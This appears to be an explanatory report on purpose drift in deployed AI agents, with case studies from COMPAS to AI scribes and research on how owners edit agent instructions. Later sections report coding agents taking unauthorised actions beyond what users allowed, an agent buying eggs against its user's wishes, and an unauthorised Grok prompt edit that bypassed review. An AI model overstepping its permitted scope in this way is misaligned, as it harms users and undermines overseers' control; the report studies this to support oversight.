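# Detecting purpose drift in deployed AI agents before it reaches consequential decisions

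## What purpose drift is and how it differs from other kinds of drift

Purpose drift is a gradual change in what people use a deployed AI system for, away from the use that someone reviewed and approved. AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks over several steps, are especially prone to it because their operators can reconfigure them in minutes. Function creep, an older and broader term from studies of surveillance and databases, covers any system that gradually takes on new functions. Purpose drift is most worrying when it leads to a consequential decision, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a decision about credit, care, housing, work or liberty.

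In an invented example of purpose drift, a housing association approves an agent that reads tenants' emails, sorts them into repairs, rent and complaints, and drafts replies for a clerk to send. In week 3 the team that runs it instructs it to flag anyone who mentions trouble paying. In week 6 they connect the rent ledger so that the drafts quote the right balance. In week 9 they ask the agent to score how likely each flagged tenant is to fall further behind, from 1 to 5, so that the clerk can answer urgent messages first. In week 12 they start copying the scores to the arrears team after the clerk has checked them. In week 15 they drop the clerk's check because it takes a morning and rarely changes anything. By summer the arrears team is starting eviction proceedings, beginning with the tenants who scored 5. The agent now helps to choose whom to evict, a use that nobody proposed or reviewed.

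### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, which interprets requests and works out what to do next. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts around the model as instructions, memory, tools, access controls, human approvals and logging. Most of these are settings, which the agent's owner can often change without a programmer. The owner is the person or team that runs the agent and can change its configuration, as distinct from the company that made the model. Microsoft's *Tour your agent in Copilot Studio* shows that the model, instructions, tools, data sources and channels are all available through menus in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents.

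| Part | What it does | How it can change without code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets requests and plans steps | The owner picks another in the agent's settings |
| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language | The owner retypes them |
| Tools | Let the agent act on other systems, for example by sending email or altering a record | The owner adds one from a menu |
| Credentials | Determine which systems and records the tools can reach | The agent may inherit the access of whoever sets it to work |
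| Data sources | Supply the documents and records behind its answers | The owner connects a source or switches on web search |
| Memory | Keeps information from earlier interactions | It fills up through use, with no edit at all |
| Approval steps | Make the agent wait for a person | The owner rewrites the instruction or workflow that contains the step |
| Output destination | Carries results to a chat, an inbox, a database or another agent | The owner connects a new channel or tool |

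Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* states that owners can set up agents and their automated workflows by describing what they want in plain language. It also states that whoever builds an agent is solely responsible for its design and implementation.

An approval step can be a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "ask before sending", or a control that the workflow enforces. A written step is gone if someone deletes the sentence, and the model may ignore it anyway. To remove an enforced step, someone has to alter the workflow. IMDA suggests that organisations consider enforced controls over written ones, especially for higher-risk actions.

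IMDA also separates an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can choose how to act. An agent with read-only access to a rent ledger has a smaller action-space than one that can write to it. Autonomy ranges from needing a person's approval for every action to acting while a person only observes. Together, action-space and autonomy make up the agent's authority.

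Authority can drift too, and this is easy to confuse with purpose drift. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, a proposed inventory format for agents, define "agentic authority drift" as a change in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do, which can happen while the model and application code look the same as before. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a coding agent adds a connector that borrows a workspace-wide credential, and the tests pass because the test environment authorises every tool. The deployed agent can now reach much more than its task requires, though its purpose may be unchanged. Purpose can also change when authority doesn't. When the arrears team began to pick eviction cases by score, the housing agent had a new purpose but no new tools, credentials or freedom. A record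 of authority is therefore good evidence about purpose drift, but it can't be the only evidence.

### Function creep, and why small steps add up to a change of kind

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but Koops (2021) found in *The concept of function creep* that none had analysed it. Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

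The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. An agent's owner can define this in an approved purpose, a written statement of what the agent is for, whom it affects and which uses are prohibited. "Transformative" means a change in kind, so an agent that sorts twice as many emails as last year doesn't count as creep.

The change happened "imperceptibly" in the sense that the housing team didn't notice its edits amounted to a different system, even though it made each one deliberately and in plain view. Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation on the grounds that people don't sufficiently acknowledge the change as transformative, so the discussion it calls for doesn't take place. That makes the change "therewith contestable", since people who would have objected never had the chance and their objections still stand. A contestable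 change is not necessarily wrong, and the housing association might have debated an arrears score openly and adopted one, with safeguards.

According to Koops, calling a change "function creep" exposes it as non-linear even though it looks linear. This is partly because small changes add up. If a reviewer compares each version of an agent only with the previous one and accepts any difference smaller than *t*, then after *n* edits the agent can be almost *n × t* away from where it started without ever failing review. Comparing every version with the baseline, the version that last went through a full review, solves this problem.

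But some properties of a system can't be found by adding up the changes to it. Whether a tenant's home depends on the agent's output is a yes-or-no matter, and the answer can change at a step smaller than any before it. In the housing example, it changed without any edit. A measure of how much has changed will tend to miss this unless somebody also asks what the output is now used to decide.

The reviewer's sense of what is normal also shifts with the system. Markus Naarttijärvi traced this in Swedish surveillance law in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1970s act allowed preventive surveillance of foreigners whom Sweden wished to deport but could not, usually no more than three people a year, and in 1988 a parliamentary committee ruled out any further exception. In 2007 the government justified much broader powers by citing the old act as a precedent.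 *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, similarly argues that privacy rules take their thresholds from social norms, which shift as people get used to being watched, and that a law that ignores each minor encroachment contributes to this shift. In the same way, someone who has worked with the week-9 housing agent for three weeks will judge the week-12 edit against week 9.

Vague wording makes purpose drift easier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes how legal rules with unclear boundaries expand in small steps, and an approved purpose can do the same. A purpose worded as "supports tenancy management" would have covered all five of the housing team's edits, and probably the evictions.

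Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, objects to the idea that a system has a proper function from which it strays. The essay argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is their normal way of operating and calling it an exception gives a false impression of control. This seems right for agents, since a product with an "add tool" menu is designed to be given new functions. Kornweitz also denies that anyone can clearly delimit a system's functionality. That claim is broader but less damaging for an owner, because purpose drift is a departure from a document, and a document can have clear limits even where the technology has none. Clear limits don't guarantee that the people who wrote the document chose the right ones or asked the people affected. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is modest. It involves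 assessing the system regularly and, where its use has changed, either arguing openly that the change fits what the system is supposed to do or taking steps to make the change more acceptable.

### Three routes to a new purpose

The most familiar route to purpose drift is a new function. The owner adds a tool, a data source or an instruction, and the agent starts doing something it did not do before, as the housing agent did when it began to score tenants. Naarttijärvi calls this growth in width or scope, and observes that most discussion of function creep is limited to it. This route is the easiest to detect because the addition shows up in the agent's configuration.

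An owner can also remove a safeguard without changing the system's function. Naarttijärvi calls these changes safeguard rollbacks and distinguishes them from function creep because the stated aim remains largely the same. When Sweden allowed its signals-intelligence agency to collect from fibre-optic cables in 2008, the police could not direct the collection. In 2013 they gained that power, provided they received no information about open criminal investigations. In 2019 Sweden replaced that condition with a rule against using the material in such investigations. People usually argue for a rollback by saying that the safeguard makes the system less effective, which is often true because the safeguard was meant to limit the system.

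In AI agents, a safeguard is harder to separate from the purpose than it is in surveillance law. If reviewers approved an agent that drafts scores for a clerk to check, the clerk's check is part of what they approved. Removing the clerk turns the agent from an adviser into something closer to a decision-maker, even though its instructions have not changed.

On the remaining route, people take output that the agent already produces and use it for something else, as the arrears team did. Nobody edits anything, so an owner who watches only the configuration will not see this happen. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, cite an argument by Dahl and Sætnan that creep occurs partly because users are creative, which places the cause with the people around the system rather than in the technology.

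Naarttijärvi's remaining category, altered affordances, concerns changes in what a technology makes it possible to do, and it helps to explain why output becomes tempting to reuse. Swedish legislators kept describing communications metadata as much less sensitive than content, in nearly the same words, while the metadata grew from a list of numbers dialled on a landline into a minute-by-minute record of where a phone had been. The same permission therefore came to cover much more information. Swapping in a stronger model has a similar effect. The agent's approved purpose is still worded correctly, but scores that were once too rough to act on may now be good enough to rely on.

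### Other things called drift

Data drift is a change in a system's inputs from those its makers tested it on. For example, tenants might start asking about a new housing benefit whose rules no test covered.

Performance decline means the system does the same job less well. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) reports Rath's simulation of 847 agent workflows, in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions and cut the rate of successful tasks by 42%.

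An agent can also depart from its task within a single session. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31.

That last kind looks most like purpose drift. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a series of steps that each feel reasonable but add up to a violation, a description that would also fit purpose drift. In the egg case, however, the agent departed from its user's request, and stricter controls on the agent might have stopped it. In purpose drift, by contrast, the agent may do exactly what its owner asks every time. It can pass its accuracy tests throughout, and good results will, if anything, encourage people to find more uses for it. The paper's label "data_drift" can also confuse readers, because it means that an agent has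 widened its access to data, not that its inputs have changed.

No one has yet counted cases of purpose drift as such. The nearest figures come from Wang and colleagues, who classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. They found 56 cases of accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent's conduct moves away from its intended role over repeated interactions, and 44 in which authority delegated for one purpose gradually extended to broader activities. The second group is close to purpose drift, although it also includes access that remained after the reason for it had ended. Neither number measures how common the problem is, because the incidents come from two public repositories of press-reported harms and controversies, and the press will seldom report on an agent that takes on a second task without causing visible trouble.

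### Review at launch, edits every week

An organisation typically reviews an agent once, before launch, but the agent's owner may go on editing it every week. In Copilot Studio, the owner publishes an edit by pressing a button, and a few minutes later the latest changes reach every connected channel, according to the University of Texas' staff guide *Copilot Studio (Full) Basics*.

IMDA warns that small modifications can cascade in complex systems, and suggests sorting changes by risk. Minor changes such as prompt refinements may get a lighter review, material ones such as model updates or adjustments to autonomy may need a full one, and changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. The housing team's edits are hard to sort this way. The flag in week 3 and the score in week 9 both look like prompt refinements. The ledger and the copied scores are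 routine connections between systems the association already owns. Only the loss of the clerk's check in week 15 clearly counts as an adjustment to autonomy, and by then the arrears team has had the scores for three weeks. To classify the week-9 edit as affecting high-stakes decisions, someone would have had to foresee a use that the arrears team had not yet thought of.

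## Documented cases of systems that came to shape decisions they were not approved for

The six cases described here are useful because lawsuits, inquiries and regulators put many of the steps on record. None involves a language-model agent that its owner reconfigured from a menu, and several predate such agents. The facts of one case, nH Predict, are still in dispute.

### COMPAS: from treatment planning to sentencing

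COMPAS is a program that scores a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten and separately lists needs such as housing, work and drug treatment. Justice Bradley wrote in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. At first, only probation and parole departments used tools of this kind. A sentencing judge also weighs aims such as deterrence and retribution, and a forecast of reoffending has little bearing on those.

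Wisconsin's Department of Corrections made COMPAS its statewide tool in 2012. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes a presentation that year in which Jared Hoy, a department official, spoke of a "giant correctional pinball machine" where officers could use the scores at every "decision point". The department also attached the assessment to the presentence report, the confidential file that a judge reads before sentencing someone for a felony, so the score reached judges, who had a different decision to make. Yet an undated set of slides under Hoy's name, Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS*, lists "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things COMPAS is not.

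In February 2013, Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, came before Judge James Babler with a plea deal for a year in county jail. Babler saw Zilly's high COMPAS score for violent reoffending, called the assessment "about as bad as it could be" and instead imposed two years in state prison. Nine months later, Tim Brennan, one of COMPAS's two creators, testified for the defense that he had not designed it for sentencing. He said he had wanted to stay away from the courts but had "gradually softened" because they make so many of the decisions. Babler cut the sentence by six months, to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have imposed without COMPAS.

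Eric Loomis's presentence report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) dates the report to 23 July 2013. Twenty days later, the prosecutor cited Loomis's high scores as factors in the sentence. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision for fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge also held a drive-by shooting against Loomis, who denied taking part in it.

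At a hearing in January 2015, David Thompson, a forensic psychologist called by the defence, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration. In Rosenberg's account of the testimony, the tool was meant to sort people into risk groups, as a car insurer does, so that a department could budget for supervision and direct people to suitable programmes. The score therefore describes a group, and Thompson said that a 95% conviction rate at trial would likewise be no reason to skip the next defendant's trial and enter a guilty verdict. He also testified that the COMPAS training manuals rule out its use in sentencing, and that judges did not know which state's population they were comparing a defendant with. The prosecution called no witnesses. Judge Horne denied the motion and said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

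The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016 and let judges continue to use COMPAS, within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report that includes a score must carry written cautions, including that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. Judges may treat the score as one relevant factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the terms of probation and judging whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, though it may not be the determining factor in that last judgment. Allowing the score in that judgment is hard to reconcile with the ban on using it to decide on prison, because a judge who concludes that community supervision would be unsafe has few alternatives to prison. Northpointe's successor,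 equivant, summed up the ruling as "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing" in the full title of its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*.

The judge therefore had the written limit in the file and still cited the score. Defence lawyers objected, in Zilly's case within a year of statewide adoption, but the state's highest court did not set limits until four years after adoption. The earliest useful check would have been in 2012, when the department was about to send the score to judges and could have asked what decisions they would use it for.

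Michigan discussed using COMPAS in presentence reports with people who were likely to object before that use spread. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), the department set up a committee in 2012 with prosecutors, appellate defenders and the courts to discuss the change, but the committee could not agree on what to include. The department then ran a pilot in Kalamazoo County from August 2015, which began with the needs assessment and covered almost 350 reports in a year. The two judges involved wrote that the new information had not altered their sentences but had helped them match probation terms to the person. Nobody appears to have tested this impression against their earlier sentences.

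### Robodebt: the same data matching without the officer

Australia's welfare agency had compared recipients' reported earnings with tax records for years before the Robodebt scheme began. It treated a mismatch only as a lead for an officer to investigate, often by asking an employer for pay records, and handled about 20,000 such cases a year.

In 2015 the government adopted an automated version to save money, and the agency launched it online in 2016. The software took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But entitlement depended on income in each actual fortnight, so someone who worked for six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned money while on benefits. Recipients now had to disprove the averaged figure, and if they could not, the agency treated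 the apparent overpayment as a debt. By the end of 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Naarttijärvi calls this kind of change a safeguard rollback. The stated aim of recovering overpayments stayed the same, but a step that had turned a suspicion into evidence disappeared. The change was also less gradual than most purpose drift, because ministers approved the main part of it as a budget measure.

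In late 2014, before the launch, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023 found that the proposal put to ministers did not mention the averaging or any need to change the law. Recipients began to complain publicly within months of the launch. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal foundation, but the agency did not appeal and kept using the method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same month the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

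A rule requiring a new review whenever a human check is removed would have caught Robodebt before the first letter went out. In a sense that review took place, because lawyers examined the plan and reached the right conclusion. But they had no power to delay the launch, and the proposal went forward without their advice attached.

### VI-SPDAT: from screening question to place in the queue

The VI-SPDAT is a short questionnaire for homeless people. OrgCode Consulting, a Canadian firm, and Community Solutions, an American non-profit, released it in 2013 so that outreach workers could quickly pick out who needed a longer assessment. Under the second version's scoring guide, a single adult who scored eight or more qualified for "an assessment for" permanent supportive housing (a subsidised home with services attached) rather than for the housing itself.

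Federal rules required local homelessness networks to assess everyone in a standard way and to house people in order of priority, but did not specify which tool to use. Many networks adopted the VI-SPDAT, which was meant to prioritize people for a housing assessment, and in effect used its scores to rank them for housing itself. Where there were far fewer homes than people with high scores, a point or two could decide who got one.

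Local committees made this change separately and recorded it in their own written policies, so the records were public but scattered. Researchers drew attention to the consequences. By 2018 they had found that the same person could get quite different scores on different occasions. In 2019 C4 Innovations, a research and training firm, reported that white people tended to score higher than people of colour and so had a better chance of supportive housing. At the end of 2020, seven years after the questionnaire's release, OrgCode announced that it would phase it out.

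The reliability studies tested whether the score was good enough for its new use. Anyone could have done an easier check on the day a network adopted the tool, by comparing the scoring guide with the local ranking policy to see whether the guide supported the way the policy used the score.

### nH Predict: a disputed case

nH Predict estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit, by comparing the patient with records of earlier ones. A company called naviHealth developed it, and UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. UnitedHealth describes the tool as a guide that helps staff and families plan care. It denies using it to make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

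In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it relied on the estimate to end payment for care that the patients' doctors thought necessary. The health news outlet STAT reported that year that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If the report is right, a performance target for employees changed the tool's purpose, and that change would leave no trace in the software.

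The complaint also states that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so this is not an error rate for all denials. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The timing of this increase fits the allegation but does not show what part nH Predict played.

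In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to go forward. He did not decide whether the insurer had done what the families allege.

The insurer could have settled the factual question early by comparing the date each patient's coverage ended with the date nH Predict had estimated. If the dates kept matching, even when doctors asked for more time, the estimate was determining when coverage ended.

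### Tessa: a vendor's upgrade

In February 2022, America's National Eating Disorders Association put Tessa, a chatbot for people worried about their eating and body image, on its website. Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance, drawing on an established prevention programme, and had tested it in a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk of eating disorders. Tessa ran on a platform owned by the company Cass.

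In 2022 Cass upgraded the platform with a feature that generated new answers to users' questions. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot, Tessa, and posted that it had advised her to lose weight and count calories. The association took Tessa down a day later. Its chief executive said nobody had consulted the association about the change, while Cass said its contract covered the upgrade.

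At least five months passed between the upgrade and the complaint. Throughout that time, the association could still cite the trial, but the trial had tested a chatbot that could only give answers its designers had written. Tessa made no formal decisions about anyone, but it moved beyond delivering a fixed course and started giving individual health advice to people whom that advice could seriously harm.

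Of the six systems, Tessa most closely resembles an agent that its owner has built on someone else's product. The association had edited nothing, so a log of its own edits would not have helped. Asking the chatbot a dozen questions about dieting after every platform change very probably would have helped, provided that Cass had to announce its changes.

### AI medical scribes: from note-taker to adviser

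An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medical device regulator, does not count software that only does this as a medical device. In a TGA presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine (2026) draws the line at content that nobody stated in the consultation. A scribe can tidy the grammar and summarise what the doctor and patient said, but if it generates its own diagnosis, treatment recommendation or prognosis, it may be a medical device.

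The TGA reported in July 2025 that AI medical scribes had gone beyond summarising notes. Developers maintained that their products did only that, while users said that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified, according to a passage quoted in RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*. The regulator then identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two needed further information and two were unlikely to qualify, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). The TGA noted that many scribes had begun as tools for transcription and paperwork, and that some suppliers might never have considered whether device rules applied.

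Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare* stated in 2025 that most scribes did not yet include such features. That statement concerned scribes in general, whereas the later one covers a dozen market leaders that the regulator examined closely, so the difference between them doesn't establish rapid growth.

Information Age names several of the companies but does not match products to findings, so readers cannot tell when any one scribe began to suggest diagnoses. The TGA has described the scribes as a group. Tracey Duffy, who heads the relevant division, told a conference in August 2026 that the review had found "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and a lack of monitoring controls (The Medical Republic, *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, 2026). She also announced that the regulator was moving to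 compliance action. Makers of scribes still classify them as administrative tools.

TGA's *Digital Scribes* tells suppliers to assess every new feature against the definition of a medical device, and to apply for registration before supplying one that meets it. Clinics are less able to catch such a feature because it may arrive in an update, but they can run their own test. Staff could act out a consultation in which nobody names a diagnosis, then check whether one appears in the scribe's note. Repeating the test after each update would show roughly when the scribe began adding diagnoses.

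### What the cases have in common

| System | Intended use | Later use | From change to challenge | Earliest useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Supervision and treatment planning | A factor in prison sentences | Statewide adoption in 2012; a defence challenge in 2013; limits from the state's highest court in 2016 | Ask what judges would decide with the score before sending it to them |
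| Robodebt | Leads for an officer to investigate | Debts raised without an officer's inquiry | Legal warning in 2014, before launch; averaging alone abandoned in 2019 | Stop the launch until someone answered the lawyers |
| VI-SPDAT | Screening for a longer assessment | Rank in the queue for housing | Released in 2013; research criticism by 2018; phase-out announced in 2020 | Compare the scoring guide with the local ranking policy |
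| nH Predict | Estimate to help plan care | Allegedly, a date for ending coverage | Insurer bought the developer in 2020; lawsuit in 2023 | Compare predicted dates with the dates coverage ended |
| Tessa | Prewritten prevention course | Generated health advice | Upgrade in 2022; user's complaint in May 2023 | Repeat a fixed set of questions after each platform change |
| AI scribes | Notes of what people said | Suggested diagnoses and treatments | Start unknown; regulator's report in 2025 | Run a mock consultation with no stated diagnosis after each update |

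People outside the organisation that ran the system usually reported the problem, and most of them had been harmed by it or worked for someone who had. Robodebt is the clearest exception, but the insiders' warning changed nothing. An owner who waits for complaints is relying on people who may not know that a score exists, as Zilly did not until his sentencing hearing.

In most of the cases, someone had put the intended use in writing. The COMPAS warning and the VI-SPDAT scoring guide were clear enough, but people who had them still went beyond them. It seems that nobody had both the job of comparing the document with current practice and the power to halt the system.

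The technical changes were often slight. COMPAS needed no new function to be used in court, and the VI-SPDAT's questions did not have to change for its new use either, so a review of the software alone would have found no problem with them. Tessa and the scribes had themselves changed, and a simple test of their output could have shown this.

### If creep is normal, look for it before anyone complains

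Kornweitz argues that repurposing is how algorithmic systems ordinarily work, and so would object to calling these cases failures of otherwise well-behaved systems. The history of COMPAS partly supports this view. Its creator came to accept its use in court because that was where decisions were made, and its vendor welcomed the ruling that allowed it. Michigan's committee is evidence against the stronger suggestion that control is an illusion, although its members never agreed and the department went ahead anyway.

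The essay's main example goes further than any of the six cases because aid workers were put in more danger even though the software had not changed and the data had not been put to the use they feared. The World Food Programme kept biometric records of people who received food aid, and then announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the government, which might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

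An agent's owner should expect drift and look for it. Kornweitz argues that creep "can be actively sought out" to find where a system fails and for whom. An owner who took this approach would check for new uses at set times, even if no one had reported a problem, and would also check when a new partner or recipient was added, even if the configuration had not changed. Kornweitz also criticises a proposal to make systems pause automatically whenever a new use seems incompatible with the old purpose. A pause can also hurt people who depend on the processing, for instance to obtain identity documents, so the owner needs another way to serve them before stopping the agent.

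The six cases can't show whether creep is as common as Kornweitz believes. Somebody noticed each one, and in most of them somebody had the means to sue, publish or investigate. The cases leave out undiscovered creep and systems that kept to their purpose, so they can't give a rate. The TGA's review comes closest because the regulator chose products by how widely people used them rather than by complaints. But its figure, eight out of 12, is only the share of leading scribes that probably met a legal definition in one country, and some of those may have had the functions that met it since they went on sale.

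## How owners edit agents in practice

The fullest records of how owners edit agents come from software development. A coding agent reads its standing instructions from a text file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which developers keep in the same repository as their code. The repository stores every saved change, known as a commit, with its date, author and a message, so researchers can trace how an agent's instructions have changed since the first commit.

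### Small additions, days apart

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 open-source repositories. Depending on the coding tool, between 59% and 67% of the files had changed in more than one commit. The median gap between edits was about a day for Claude Code and OpenAI Codex files and about three days for GitHub Copilot files. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three tools.

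The researchers also read 100 commits made after a file's creation. Developers added, reworded or removed instructions in 92 of them, and only tidied the file or added background notes in the other eight. Additions appeared in 66 commits, rewordings in 32 and deletions in at most 19. Rewordings came a median of 54.5 hours after the previous edit, a longer gap than for any other common type of edit. Developers who were mostly debugging instructions that misfired would be expected to reword them in quick succession. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that people edit as new requirements come up in their work. Purpose drift would take the same form, but most of these instructions concern testing, code style and architecture, and the study did not look for changes of purpose.

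Other samples give different rates. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which most files in the older .cursorrules format never changed after developers introduced them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular repositories in which developers had edited four in five sets of agent instructions after creating them.

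Owners mostly do not record why they edit their agents, a problem older than coding agents. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, collected 1,262 changes to prompts that developers had written into ordinary applications. Commit messages mentioned only 21.9% of the changes, and some of those messages read only "Update prompts". In the later census, 74% of instructions to agents had no stated reason.

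Asking owners afterwards may not establish why they changed an agent's rules. When Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners, 78% said they changed rules to correct the AI's mistakes. But in the histories of 1,540 rule changes, the most common reasons were adding new context (29%) and enriching what was already there (26%). The survey and the histories cover different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone misremembered. Still, someone investigating a change should check the history as well as the owner's explanation.

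### Why instructions pile up

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in the average instruction file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. Chakrabarti attributes this to the fact that anyone can easily add a line, but nobody can safely remove one without knowing why it is there. Two instructions may prevent the same fault, so that removing either one seems harmless but removing both brings the fault back. To rule this out, a maintainer would have to test every combination of instructions. The median file has 39 instructions, which makes 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations.

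The deletion records fit this account. The chance that someone deletes a given instruction halves about every three commits. If people were clearing out stale requirements, that chance should rise as the instruction ages. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. In Chakrabarti's model, a file holds roughly *A × S × t* instructions after *t* commits, where *A* is the number of instructions owners add per commit and *S* is the share they never individually delete, estimated at 74.5%. A file can therefore grow steadily while the agent's job stays the same, so length is a poor sign of purpose drift.

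Two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in wholesale rewrites, where a single commit removed at least three quarters of a file. Such rewrites deserve suspicion even when they look like cleanup. If the housing agent's instructions had included "do not assess tenants' finances", a rewrite could have deleted that limit without anyone deciding to lift it.

Only 0.9% of the instructions recorded a reason. To test whether reasons help, Chakrabarti had language models maintain a prompt whose requirements they had to discover by trial and error. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211% larger than they needed to be. When each model could leave comments explaining every instruction to the next model, the excess was 1.4%, and the prompts met just as many requirements. The tasks were small writing exercises, so a business team may not see a benefit of the same size.

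### How much one edit changes behaviour

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of real edits to Skills, the instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Of 2,608 Skills whose text had changed, 55% had gained or lost a rule or procedure. For added rules that named a specific command, file or identifier, the researchers wrote requests to which each rule applied and compared responses under the old and new versions. Across 16 models, compliance with the rule rose by an average of 41 percentage points. Four agents carrying out tasks in a sandbox took the required action 16 to 36 points more often under the new version. Deleting a rule reduced compliance by 27 to 33 points.

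Most of the gain came from rules that named something the old version had never mentioned. Those rules raised compliance by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model, compared with about eight for rules whose key term was already there. A reviewer with little time can therefore look for nouns that are new to the instructions. In the housing example, "rent ledger" and "arrears" would have stood out. The reviewer should also check who made the change, because 37.6% of the commits that revised a Skill carried the signature of an AI agent or bot.

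An instruction can change behaviour without describing it accurately. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them when someone wrote them down, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Similarly, an instruction that a clerk must check every score is weak evidence that a clerk checks them.

Removing a statement of limits can matter as much as adding a task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs in which they could do more than the user had authorised. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Each job had two versions, which differed only in whether they included a block stating what the user had authorised. With the block, Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model took no unauthorised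 action in any of 76 jobs. Without the block, it took unauthorised action in 13 (17.1%). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

Those figures are closer to an upper limit than an average. The researchers picked the 76 jobs by hand, and in their full benchmark of 500, where they varied several other features at once, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. The software around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of jobs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. This supports IMDA's preference for enforced controls over written ones. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in about one in five harmless tasks, but those tasks were designed to provoke overstepping, so ordinary work should produce less.

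The experiment is relevant to purpose drift because a statement of limits is the kind of text an owner might cut to shorten a prompt, though such overstepping is not itself purpose drift.

### The Grok edit of May 2025

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

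xAI's account, which VentureBeat reproduced, is that an unauthorised edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but the edit did not go through it. In the statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the process "was circumvented". It reversed the edit, promised further checks on employees' changes and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

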